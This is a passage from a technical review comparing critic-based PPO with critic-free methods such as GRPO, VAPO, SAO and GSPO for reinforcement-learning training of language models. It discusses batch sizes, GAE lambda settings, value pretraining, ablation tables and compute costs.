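| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
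| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO setting beat GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4, but this lead had disappeared at a batch size of 1,024. At that larger size, heavy bootstrapping lowered PPO's score by about 2 points, and four times as many rollouts recovered little of that. With $\alpha = 0.5$, PPO never scored more than 0.2 points below GRPO on either task. A developer with enough compute for a critic therefore risks little by using a lightly bootstrapped one, and may gain several points if batches must be small.

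For terminal agents, PPO led by 3 to 6 points at the two smaller batch sizes. PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ and 512 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 2,048, so PPO needed about 102,000 rollouts in total and GRPO needed 410,000. In mathematics, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ reached 43.0 with 3,200 rollouts, and GRPO reached 43.3 with 12,800. Each batch size is four times the previous one, so these comparisons give only a rough estimate of how many fewer rollouts PPO needs.

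The error bars understate the uncertainty in the terminal results because, with one training seed, they reflect only repeated tests of the same trained model. PPO scored higher in all four comparisons at the smaller sizes, which makes luck less likely, but each pair of comparisons shares a single GRPO run. The three-way tie at 2,048 could also hide a gap of about 2 points, which the paper's rule would still count as a tie.

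Some of GRPO's weakness in small batches comes from how it was set up. At a batch size of 4, it compared only two responses per problem. Even at a 50% success rate, half of such pairs have identical rewards and so provide no training signal. In the terminal runs, Wei and colleagues dropped groups with identical rewards without replacing them. Dynamic sampling would have given GRPO fuller batches but would have required more rollouts.

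### Equal updates and equal samples

Wei and colleagues kept the number of updates fixed, so a run with a batch 16 times as large also used 16 times as many rollouts. Their curves show the effect of using more rollouts per update, but not how best to divide a fixed number of rollouts among updates. Small batches and more updates might work better.

They also kept the policy's learning rate at $10^{-6}$ for every batch size in the language-model runs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* that keeping the rate fixed as the batch grows can make a model learn less per response. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The model learned about equally fast per response from 512 to 8,192 responses per update, but at 16,384 and 32,768 it needed 60%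 more responses to reach the same accuracy. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate, it needed 67% more, although the checkpoints were widely spaced and the true figure could be nearer 50%. PPO, on a different model, showed the same pattern, with equal learning per response from 256 to 2,048 responses per update but not at 4,096.

If a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is right for the mathematics runs at a batch size of 1,024, the square-root rule gives about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ at a batch size of 4, so the smallest runs took steps about 16 times too large. Large steps along noisy gradients probably hurt GRPO more than PPO, so tuning each method separately might shrink PPO's lead. But it might not, because smaller steps would also slow learning within a fixed number of updates. Li's team never ran PPO and GRPO on the same model, so their results don't show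 whether separate tuning would shrink the lead.

### GPU-hours

Fewer rollouts do not always mean less computation, because PPO also has to run and train the critic. Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU time each run would need in an efficient system, counting generation, training and copying new weights to the machines that generate text.

With small budgets, the critic saved more compute than its training used. PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 rollouts per update scored about as well on terminal tasks as GRPO with 512, and took an estimated 91 GPU-hours against 342. The PPO estimate excludes the critic's initial training, which took about 50 GPU-hours and served all the terminal PPO runs. Adding all of that to this one run raises PPO's total to 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's.

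When each update used many rollouts, the critic added computation without visibly improving results. At 2,048 rollouts per update, GRPO matched both PPO settings with 18 to 29% less computation. In mathematics, GRPO with 1,024 rollouts per update had the highest average score of any run, and every run with a larger batch used more computation.

Whether a critic is worth training depends on the resources each rollout uses. Generation took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time on terminal tasks, and the estimates exclude the processors that run the agents' sandboxes. Paid tools, slow software builds or a second model that grades the work would all make rollouts use more resources and strengthen the case for a critic.

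### Pretrained critics that saw the answers

The critics in these language-model runs had two advantages that an ordinary PPO critic lacks. The first was pretraining on rollouts from the starting policy. The terminal critic was pretrained on 16,000 rollouts (250 batches of 64), more than 60% of the 25,600 used in the smallest terminal run. In mathematics, pretraining used 3,200 rollouts, as many as the whole run with a batch size of 4. Adding these rollouts to PPO's totals reduces its advantage in rollouts but does not remove it.

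The second was information hidden from the policy. In mathematics, giving the critic the correct answer and a worked solution made its predictions much more accurate late in a response. At the last token, explained variance was 0.97 for a critic with the solution and 0.53 for one without. Yet the policies trained with the two critics scored within 0.3 points of each other on the five benchmarks. The two critics predicted about equally well near the start of a response, when most of the policy's choices were still to come, which may be why the extra accuracy later on made so little difference to the scores.

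PPO's largest leads in the language-model experiments come from terminal tasks, where the critic saw the grading tests and the target state of the machine. Wei and colleagues did not train a critic without this information on these tasks, and one that had to infer the goal from the task description might predict much less well over 64 turns. Developers who already grade rollouts with such tests can give them to a critic too. Each language-model setting used a single starting model of 3 or 4 billion parameters and a critic built from the same network. The batch size at which GRPO catches up with PPO could be quite different for a larger policy or a smaller critic.

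## Experiments that improve the critic or assign finer credit without one

Wei and colleagues pretrained the critics in their language-model runs and bootstrapped only lightly, and PPO rarely did much worse than GRPO in those runs. Some of the PPO runs that did much worse in earlier work used neither critic pretraining nor light bootstrapping. Experiments that change one part of the critic's training at a time can show how much of PPO's poor record came from how developers set up their critics.

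### Two settings that made PPO collapse

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) traced PPO's failure on long mathematical reasoning to two common settings. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition problems. With ordinary PPO, the model's responses soon became much shorter, and its accuracy on AIME problems was 5.6%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO.

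The first setting started the critic from a reward model's weights, as OpenAI's researchers did for InstructGPT. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so a critic with these weights predicts higher values as the response gets longer. The one-step errors are then mostly positive, and GAE adds them up, so tokens near the start get larger advantages than tokens near the end. Training favoured the early tokens, and the responses became shorter.

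Value pretraining removes this bias. Before reinforcement learning, the training code freezes the policy, samples responses from it, and trains the critic to predict their actual rewards. With this step, response length no longer collapsed. Yuan and colleagues also varied the amount of pretraining and tested each policy after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on AIME was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect the longest pretraining made the critic overfit, but they report only one run per setting, so the drop could be due to chance.

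The second setting was $\lambda = 0.95$ in the critic's training target. In a long response, the final reward then hardly reaches the targets for early tokens. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's target and kept a lower value for the policy's advantages, which they call decoupled GAE. They named the combination of both remedies VC-PPO. The table gives accuracy on AIME with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens:

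| Method | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | – | – | 35.8% |
| PPO with value pretraining | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |

With a pretrained critic but no bootstrapping, PPO still did worse than GRPO. It beat GRPO only when the policy's advantages relied on the critic's later predictions, the reverse of what Ahmadian and colleagues found on short preference tasks. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the outcome has a weight of about 0.00004 at a token 1,000 places from the end, so most tokens' advantages depend almost entirely on changes in the critic's predictions. Either those changes must have carried some useful information, or the lower noise must have made up for their errors.

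Yuan and colleagues also argue, with a derivation, that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient for any value of the policy's $\lambda$. But the derivation covers only the prediction at the current token, and errors at later tokens still bias the update unless $\lambda$ is 1.

VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9%, both with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. On graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and competitive programming (Codeforces), their scores were within a point of each other. Most of the training data was mathematical, so a better critic seems to have helped the policy learn math without making it much better at other tasks.

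### VAPO and length-adaptive λ

With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.95, each advantage depends mainly on the next 20 tokens, which is a large part of a 100-token answer but a tiny part of a 10,000-token one. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes this window proportional to the response length $l$. The weights in GAE add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, and setting this sum to $\alpha l$ gives $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha l)$, the formula that Wei and colleagues later used.

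The ByteDance team chose $\alpha = 0.05$, so each advantage depends mainly on the next 5% of the response. This makes $\lambda$ 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The bootstrapping is still heavy, since the outcome's weight at the first token is about two billionths at any response length. Wei and colleagues relied less on the critic even at their heaviest bootstrapping setting, $\alpha = 0.1$.

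VAPO adds seven changes to PPO, and the team removed them one at a time. All scores are for AIME 2024 with the same 32-billion-parameter base model:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 |
| VAPO without decoupled GAE | 33 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive λ | 45 |
| VAPO without the looser upper clipping limit | 46 |
| DAPO (no critic) | 50 |
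| VAPO without equal weight for all tokens | 53 |
| VAPO without the imitation loss | 54 |
| VAPO without groups of 16 | 55 |
| VAPO | 60 |

The three changes to value learning and advantage estimation have the largest effects, though length-adaptive $\lambda$ is nearly tied with the clipping limit. Removing any one of the three drops VAPO below DAPO. The drops from removing each of VAPO's changes individually add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55, so the changes depend on one another. The two ByteDance papers also seem to have removed different halves of decoupled GAE. The VC-PPO experiment set $\lambda$ to 1 for the policy as well, which lowered the score by about 12 points. In the VAPO experiment, the score fell by 27 points, and the reward signal decayed as it passed back through the response, which suggests that the critic's target went back to bootstrapping.

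The critic contributed less than VAPO's full ten-point lead over DAPO. Both methods use the looser clipping limit, equal token weights and groups of 16, but only VAPO has the imitation loss, which directly raises the probability of every correct response. VAPO scored 54 without that loss, so only about four points of the lead could come from the critic. Dynamic sampling also confounds this comparison, because DAPO uses it and VAPO does not. The full version of VAPO was repeatable, with peaks of 60 to 61 in three runs, and it matched DAPO's score with 60% as many steps.

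These ablations support the conclusion of *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that critics are not inherently a weakness, and they pinpoint the worst failure. A PPO run whose critic is initialized from a reward model and trained on bootstrapped targets is weak evidence of what a learned critic can do on long responses.

### SAO and training with one rollout per prompt

The ByteDance team still sampled 16 responses per prompt. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled only one in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, which suits long agent tasks whose rollouts vary widely in duration. They trained asynchronously, with some machines generating rollouts while others updated the policy. The weights can change several times before a long rollout ends, so some of its tokens come from outdated versions of the policy. Group methods make this worse because finished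 rollouts become more outdated while they wait for the rest of their group.

SAO (single-rollout asynchronous optimization) handles stale tokens with a stricter form of clipping, which Hou and colleagues call direct double-sided importance sampling (DIS). DIS divides a token's current probability by the probability recorded when the system generated it. In the mathematics runs, the update ignored any token whose ratio was below 0.7 or above 6. Ordinary PPO clipping would keep such a token if the gradient moved its ratio back towards the range.

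The critic's training differs from ordinary PPO in several ways:

- Value pretraining uses a much larger set of rollouts than usual.
- The critic gets two updates for every policy update, at five times the policy's learning rate.
- Its attention layers stay frozen and only the mixture-of-experts layers train, because most of the critic's unstable gradients came from attention.
- GAE skips text that comes from tools and connects the last token of one action to the first token of the next.
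- The critic's target uses $\lambda = 1$, and the policy uses the length-adaptive formula with $\alpha = 1.5$, which leaves the outcome about half its weight at the first token.

Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems with Python. Every run used 128 rollouts per update, drawn from 128 prompts with SAO and 16 prompts with GRPO.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT Nov 2025 | IMOAnswerBench |
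|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| GRPO with DIS | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 |
| SAO, DIS only | 94.2 | 71.5 | 86.7 | 71.3 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 |

Most of SAO's lead over plain GRPO comes from the clipping, since adding DIS to GRPO closed 65 to 80% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so its scores come from a much shorter run. SAO's remaining lead over GRPO with DIS is about four points on each benchmark and appeared only after roughly 400 steps.

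The paper does not define the row labelled "DIS only", but it seems to be SAO without its special critic training. If so, replacing groups with a critic added 0.7 points on AIME, and training that critic better added another 3.1.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues for models to fix, the starting model scored 23.0%, the model trained with GRPO with DIS scored 27.0%, and the model trained with SAO scored 29.8%. The SAO model fixed 14 more issues than the GRPO model. This result is the closest to the long agent tasks that Hou and colleagues designed SAO for, but it is also the least certain, because they report no repeated training runs.

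### What SAO's ablations show

Hou and colleagues tested several variants on two of the mathematics benchmarks:

| Variant | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All critic weights trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| VAPO without DIS | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Running mean of past rewards | 79.8 | 55.3 |
| GRPO with DIS | 93.5 | 70.8 |

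SAO's advantage over GRPO with DIS depends on several details. With a single critic update, SAO scores higher on AIME but lower on BeyondAIME. When all the critic's weights are trained, it scores lower on AIME but higher on BeyondAIME. There is no obvious reason why freezing attention should add seven points on one set of competition problems and almost nothing on another, so part of these differences is probably noise.

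Another comparison in the paper supports the same conclusion. After 400 steps, SAO scored 89.8 on AIME, less than the 91.3 listed for VAPO, whose training collapsed at around step 90. Training with a critic that assigns one value to each whole turn scored 85.8 or 87.3, depending on how the critic computed the value, so the advantage of turn-level credit in *Turn-PPO* did not carry over to this setting.

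The running-mean baseline replaced the critic with the mean of each prompt's last eight rewards. Hou and colleagues call its performance decent, but it scored slightly below the starting model on AIME. Xu and Ding's version had matched GRPO, but it began with measured starting values and gradually gave outdated results less weight. A plain window of eight fills only after a prompt has appeared eight times in training, and by then the oldest rewards come from a much weaker policy.

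Hou and colleagues also simulated users whose preferences change. The policy wrote short texts in a style of its choice, and a language model judge gave a reward of 1 only if the text was good and in the currently preferred style. The preferred style changed from cute to *chuunibyou*, the melodramatic voice of a teenager with imaginary powers, and then to classical. The policy trained with SAO switched styles soon after each change. A policy trained with the mean of the last 128 rewards as its baseline recovered more slowly and settled at a lower reward.

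Group methods don't fit this setting, because a real user normally sees one response and reacts once. But the simulation compares the critic with a weak alternative, a single mean for all prompts, which ignores differences in difficulty. A shorter window or faster forgetting would also have reduced the mean's lag. The result shows that a critic can keep up with a moving target, but leaves open whether a simpler baseline could too.

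### SAO without a pretrained critic

SAO's pretrained critic is not public, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li²SAO*, rebuilt the method without value pretraining. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics for 500 steps, once with plain text answers and once with a Python tool. The table gives the lead of their single-rollout version over GRPO, in percentage points averaged over three years of AIME problems:

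| Task | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | −9.9 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| With Python | −6.0 | – | +1.4 |

Bai and colleagues blame the early deficit on the untrained critic. When policy updates began at step 10, the critic's explained variance was about −3 in the text task and −5 in the tool task, and it reached zero at around steps 30 and 36. An untrained critic explains the tool task well, since the policy was behind from the beginning and caught up as the critic improved. But it does not explain the text task, where the two methods started level and the gap opened only after step 50, when explained variance was already positive. Positive explained variance is apparently not enough to prevent a deficit, since it doesn't necessarily mean the critic predicts better within a response.

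Their remedy, Li²SAO, starts with groups and later switches to single rollouts. During the first phase, the policy learns from GRPO's advantages, while the critic learns to predict how far each response's reward will lie above or below the group mean. Recognising an easy prompt no longer lowers the loss, so the critic has to learn what separates good responses from bad ones. Its training also leaves out the opening that responses in a group share, because that text can't distinguish them. Training switches to single rollouts once the critic passes thresholds for explained variance and for ranking responses correctly. Bai and colleagues report that Li²SAO matches or beats GRPO early in training and ends higher than the simpler version.

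### Mixing the critic with the group mean

Other hybrids keep both baselines throughout training. EVPO, by Pan and colleagues, measures the critic's explained variance on each batch. It uses the critic if the explained variance is positive and the group mean otherwise.

Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, proposed a gradual version called TETHER. The baseline is a weighted average of RLOO's leave-one-out mean $b_i$ and the critic's prediction:

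$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,b_i + \rho\,V(s_t)$$

The weight $\rho$ starts at 0. After each update, the code calculates which weight would have best predicted the latest rewards and moves $\rho$ a little towards it. The new weight applies only from the next batch on, so no response affects its own baseline.

Averaging the critic and the group mean can give a more accurate baseline than either alone. If each has a mean squared error of 0.04 and their errors are independent, an equal mixture has an error of 0.02, whereas EVPO must choose one of them and so has an error of 0.04. The advantage of mixing shrinks when one baseline is much better than the other or when the batch is too small to estimate $\rho$ well.

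In experiments with 4-billion-parameter models, TETHER achieved a higher training reward than the critic alone on all four tasks. It beat the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles and on formal proofs, matched it on predicting program outputs, and trailed it on Sudoku. $\rho$ rose highest on Sudoku, even though the critic alone did worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic eventually became useful, but that its bad early predictions had already set the policy back. Their critics had only 20 updates of warm-up, so the Sudoku result is more evidence for proper value pretraining.

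### Critics that see the answer

The same paper tests critics that are given information the policy lacks. As with any baseline, this information must not depend on the response being scored. The critic can therefore use a reference answer or the other responses in the group, but not a verifier's comments on the response itself.

The critic with extra information achieved the highest training reward in all four comparisons. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell at a time. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a half-filled grid, while a critic given the solution only has to compare the grid with it. On program outputs, the extra information was the other three responses and their rewards. An ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean on this task, and the better-informed critic did better than both.

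Wei and colleagues had found almost no benefit from showing the critic worked solutions to math problems. The tasks may explain the difference, because an early mistake in Sudoku makes every later position unsolvable, and a critic that sees the solution can spot the mistake at once. The measurements also differ, since Venkatraman and colleagues compared rewards during training, while Wei and colleagues compared scores on separate benchmarks.

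Adding a little bootstrapping, by lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.999888, clearly improved both kinds of critic on the puzzle mixture. Over 8,192 tokens, this small change reduces the outcome's weight at the first token to 40%. That is close to the settings that worked well for Wei and colleagues. Many comparisons include only 0.95 and 1, so they don't test values in this range.

### Critics that reason before they predict

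Shan and colleagues argue that a single pass through the network is too little computation for a critic. In support, they cite a proof that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some decision problems have values that no transformer of fixed depth can compute in one pass. The proof concerns worst cases, so it does not show that predicting whether a mathematics solution will succeed is one of those problems.

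Their alternative, GenAC, is a critic that evaluates each segment of about 120 tokens in the policy's response by writing about 300 tokens of reasoning and then giving a score from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, since the same partial solution has a higher expected reward when a stronger model continues it.

The generative critic's predictions had 20% lower squared error than an ordinary critic's on familiar problems and 52% lower on AIME 2024. It picked the better of two possible next segments 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary critic. Its accuracy also rose with model size, while the ordinary critic's did not.

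The trained policy improved much less. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 51.9% with GenAC, 50.9% with VC-PPO and 50.0% with GRPO. The VC-PPO and GRPO figures are means of three runs, while GenAC had only one. The best VC-PPO run reached 51.2%. GenAC's lead over the VC-PPO average comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and it was slightly behind on the other four benchmarks combined.

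Shan and colleagues report that GenAC took 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO, including the critic's initial training. They did not test GRPO with that much computation. They calculated that longer segments or less frequent critic training would reduce GenAC's computation, but did not test either change.

### Small critics and the policy's own activations

Another way to make critics more attractive is to reduce the compute they need. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found that a critic of 0.6 billion parameters could guide a policy of 8 billion, though not as well as a full-size critic. Averaging two small critics hardly helped at first, because they started from the same weights, saw the same data and made the same errors. When each critic instead trained on a different half of the responses to every prompt, their predictions diverged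 and the average became more useful.

The complete method, AsyPPO, beat ordinary PPO by more than 6% with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% with 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter policies. It reduced peak memory by 20% but shortened steps of roughly 800 seconds by only about 20 seconds. AsyPPO also ignores the advantages of tokens on which the two critics agree most closely. In one test with the 4-billion-parameter policy, this filter alone added about six points, so much of the improvement may come from the choice of tokens rather than better value estimates.

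Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, replaced the critic with a linear regression on the policy's own activations. Their method, POISE, samples two responses to each prompt. For each response, the regression predicts the expected reward from the activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning, along with a measure of how uncertain the policy was about its tokens. The prediction from one response serves as the baseline for the other. When Choi and colleagues instead used a response's own activations for its baseline, which made the baseline depend on the tokens it helped to score, accuracy on mathematics fell from 50.1% to 40.7%.

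The case for sampling so few responses per prompt rests on a short calculation. Suppose a batch of $B$ rollouts contains $m$ responses to each prompt, and the quality of the baseline is fixed. The covariance of the gradient estimate is then

$$\text{Cov}(\hat{g}) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the scatter among responses to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ is the scatter among the average gradients of different prompts. If $\Sigma_b$ is a tenth of $\Sigma_w$, going from one response per prompt to eight increases the variance by 64%. Group methods accept this in return for a better baseline. The ByteDance team's ablation conflicts with the calculation, since VAPO has a critic and still gained five points from groups of 16. Their explanation is that right and wrong answers to the same prompt make an informative contrast.

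POISE averaged 58.1% over 17 benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, against 56.8% for DAPO and 56.4% for RLOO with two responses. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, POISE averaged 49.9%, DAPO 48.0% and RLOO 48.3%. In a separate comparison on mathematics, PPO with a full-size critic and a prediction at every token scored 49.3%, slightly below POISE's 50.1%.

POISE gives all tokens of a response the same baseline, so it doesn't assign them different credit. If it can match PPO, the token-level credit from PPO's critic helped little in that experiment, and a good estimate of each prompt's difficulty provided most of the benefit.

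### Finer credit without a critic

Several methods try to tell good steps from bad ones without learning a value function. The most direct is to sample fresh continuations from the middle of a response, as VinePPO does. Shan and colleagues estimate that, with four continuations at every 120-token segment, this takes 4.3 times as much computation as PPO and nearly eight times as much as GRPO. The estimate assumes short segments, and sampling at fewer points would reduce the computation in proportion.

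In agent tasks, some of these comparisons need no extra sampling. Several rollouts may reach the same state, such as the same page of a web shop, and the training code can then compare the actions that followed. GiGPO uses this idea, but it needs states that repeat exactly. That can happen in multi-turn tasks with a limited number of situations, but hardly ever in free text. The *Optimal Token Baseline* does not need repeated states, but it cannot detect that a particular step was wrong.

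Self-distillation gets a signal for every token from the language model itself. The training code gives a copy of the model extra information, such as the correct answer or feedback on a failed attempt, and trains the policy to match the probabilities the copy assigns to each token. Unlike a critic, the copy can use comments on the finished response. But the method changes the training objective, so an unsuitable copy can pull the policy in the wrong direction, whereas an inaccurate baseline only adds noise. As Venkatraman and colleagues point out, the copy may favour reasoning that makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer, and several such methods needed careful tuning to match GRPO.

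### How much the results owe to tuning

Nearly all these papers introduce a method and compare it with baselines that the same researchers ran, so results from other teams are a useful check. VC-PPO beat GRPO by 9.9 points in Yuan and colleagues' original experiment and by 0.9 in Shan and colleagues' three-run comparison. Shan and colleagues used a smaller model, shorter responses and a different set of benchmarks, but they also set $\lambda$ to 1 for the policy. Yuan and colleagues had lost to GRPO with that setting, so the later comparison may understate how well VC-PPO performs and make GenAC look better by contrast.

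SAO is a similar case. In the published results, it led GRPO with DIS by four points. When Bai and colleagues rebuilt it, it trailed on text-only mathematics and led by 1.4 points with tools. They used a much smaller model and left out the pretraining that Hou and colleagues consider essential, so this is not a failed replication. Still, a team without a good pretrained critic should not expect the published gain.

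In Hou and colleagues' asynchronous set-up, VAPO scored seven points higher than plain GRPO on AIME 2025, but both runs collapsed and GRPO with DIS overtook VAPO. A method developed for synchronous training can do badly in an asynchronous test for reasons unrelated to its critic.

Hou and colleagues made their comparison fairer by giving GRPO their own clipping, which cut SAO's lead on AIME from 13 points to four. Most of the other comparisons lack a similar control. The critic usually gets a new training schedule, extra pretraining and a search over settings, while GRPO keeps its defaults.

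Random variation is also large compared with many of the claimed gains. Shan and colleagues' three GRPO runs differed by 0.7 points in average accuracy and by 2.3 points on AIME 2024. A lead of one or two points from a single run is therefore weak evidence, both for GenAC and in the comparison between POISE and PPO.

Runs with equal numbers of rollouts can still have unequal compute budgets. Venkatraman and colleagues gave each run with a critic two more eight-GPU machines than the matching group-mean run. This doubled the hardware for the puzzle mixture and increased it by 50% for Sudoku. They did not test how well the group-mean runs would have performed with the extra machines.

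## What laboratories report from large training runs

Most of the experiments so far used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. Laboratories' reports on their own models cover larger models and longer runs, but they usually describe a single method that worked, without a matching run of the alternative.

### DeepSeek's case for GRPO

R1-Zero, the version of DeepSeek's reasoning model trained only through reinforcement learning, shows that a long run can succeed without a critic. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it trained for 10,400 updates, with 16 responses to each of 32 questions per update, or about 5.3 million responses in total. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

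DeepSeek's researchers dropped the critic partly because of memory and tuning, and partly because the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response. Reasoning models often go back and correct themselves, so a partial response containing an error may still lead to a correct answer. But self-correction also leaves less to predict, because if the policy recovers from most of its errors, an error barely lowers the true chance of success and an accurate critic's estimate would barely change.

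The paper's appendix compares the two methods on the MATH dataset, using a model with 16 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ but came close with $\lambda = 1$. Ahmadian and colleagues had found the same sensitivity to $\lambda$ on short preference tasks. The appendix describes tuning only $\lambda$ for PPO, and a developer can avoid that work by starting from $\lambda = 1$. This weakens the tuning argument for dropping the critic, though the memory argument still holds.

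The appendix also argues that PPO's usual KL penalty discourages long responses. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so the penalties add up over the response. Suppose the log ratio between the policy and the reference model averages 0.05 per token and $\beta$ is 0.001, the value DeepSeek used. A 1,000-token response then loses 0.05, and a 10,000-token response loses 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. GRPO puts the penalty in the loss instead, so a token's update doesn't include the penalties on later tokens.

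This argument is about the KL penalty and has little to do with the critic. RLOO has no critic and puts the penalty in the reward, while a PPO run can put it in the loss or leave it out. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates, which keeps the penalty small whether it is in the reward or the loss.

### Open-Reasoner-Zero's case for PPO

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University tried to reproduce R1-Zero's results with a critic. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with plain PPO, a 0-or-1 reward and no KL penalty. Rewards and response lengths rose at every model size.

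They set $\lambda$ to 1 because a large run collects enough data to average out the noise, which leaves little reason to accept bias from the critic. In their test, $\lambda = 0.95$ made the reward rise much more slowly, and response length collapsed. They also left out discounting because it rewards the model for finishing early.

They trained the 7-billion-parameter model with the KL penalty in the reward, with it in the loss, and without it. Training without the penalty was the most stable and gave the best growth in response length. The penalty slowed training in both placements, so moving it into the loss, as GRPO does, did not remove its drawbacks.

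Hu and colleagues' table compares their largest model with two critic-free models built on the same Qwen2.5-32B base. They tested the published DAPO model themselves and took the scores for DeepSeek's model from DeepSeek's paper.

| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B | GRPO | 47.0 | – | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | DAPO | 48.3 | 37.9 | 71.8 | 16.0 |
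| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | PPO, λ = 1 | 48.1 | 36.0 | 92.2 | 55.5 |

PPO and GRPO score within about a point of each other on all three shared benchmarks. DAPO scores 16% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, so the low score is probably due to the format of its answers rather than gaps in its knowledge of science.

Hu and colleagues reached these scores in a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but they don't show that the critic was responsible, because the number of responses per step can differ between projects and the two projects used different training problems. In Hu and colleagues' own test, the reward levelled off early with 7,500 problems and kept rising with 57,000.

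They prefer PPO because they believe a critic can detect harmful patterns such as repetitive loops. GRPO gives every token in a correct response the same positive advantage, including any tokens in a loop, and they think this can lead to collapse. They cite discussions among other developers for the collapse itself.

With $\lambda = 1$ the critic helps less directly than this suggests. Suppose it predicts a 0.7 chance of success before a loop and 0.1 inside it. If the answer is wrong, the token that starts the loop gets an advantage of −0.7 and the tokens inside get −0.1, which correctly penalises the starting token most. But if the answer is correct, the starting token gets +0.3 and the tokens inside get +0.9. No token in a correct response gets a negative advantage before normalisation, so the policy still has to learn from failed responses that loops are harmful.

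### Qwen's diagnosis of collapse

The most serious report of GRPO failing is *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team found that long GRPO runs with very large models could collapse, often permanently. Going back to an earlier checkpoint didn't help, and neither did changing the clipping limits, allowing longer responses or using different prompts.

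Zheng and colleagues blame the importance ratio, the probability ratio $\rho_t$ that PPO clips. Large runs generate many responses at once and split them into smaller batches, so the policy has already changed by the later batches. The ratio is meant to correct for this change. They argue that it cannot do so at a single token, because the policy sampled only one token from that position's distribution, and that it instead adds noise that builds up over long responses.

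Having only one sample per position does not by itself invalidate the token-level ratio, since training also averages over many rollouts. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies bias as the problem. The token-level ratio has low variance, but it corrects only for the choice of one token and not for the changed probability of the text before it. The ratio for the whole response removes this bias, but it multiplies thousands of token ratios and can become extremely noisy.

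Qwen's remedy, GSPO, keeps GRPO's advantages and uses one ratio per response, the geometric mean of its token ratios:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

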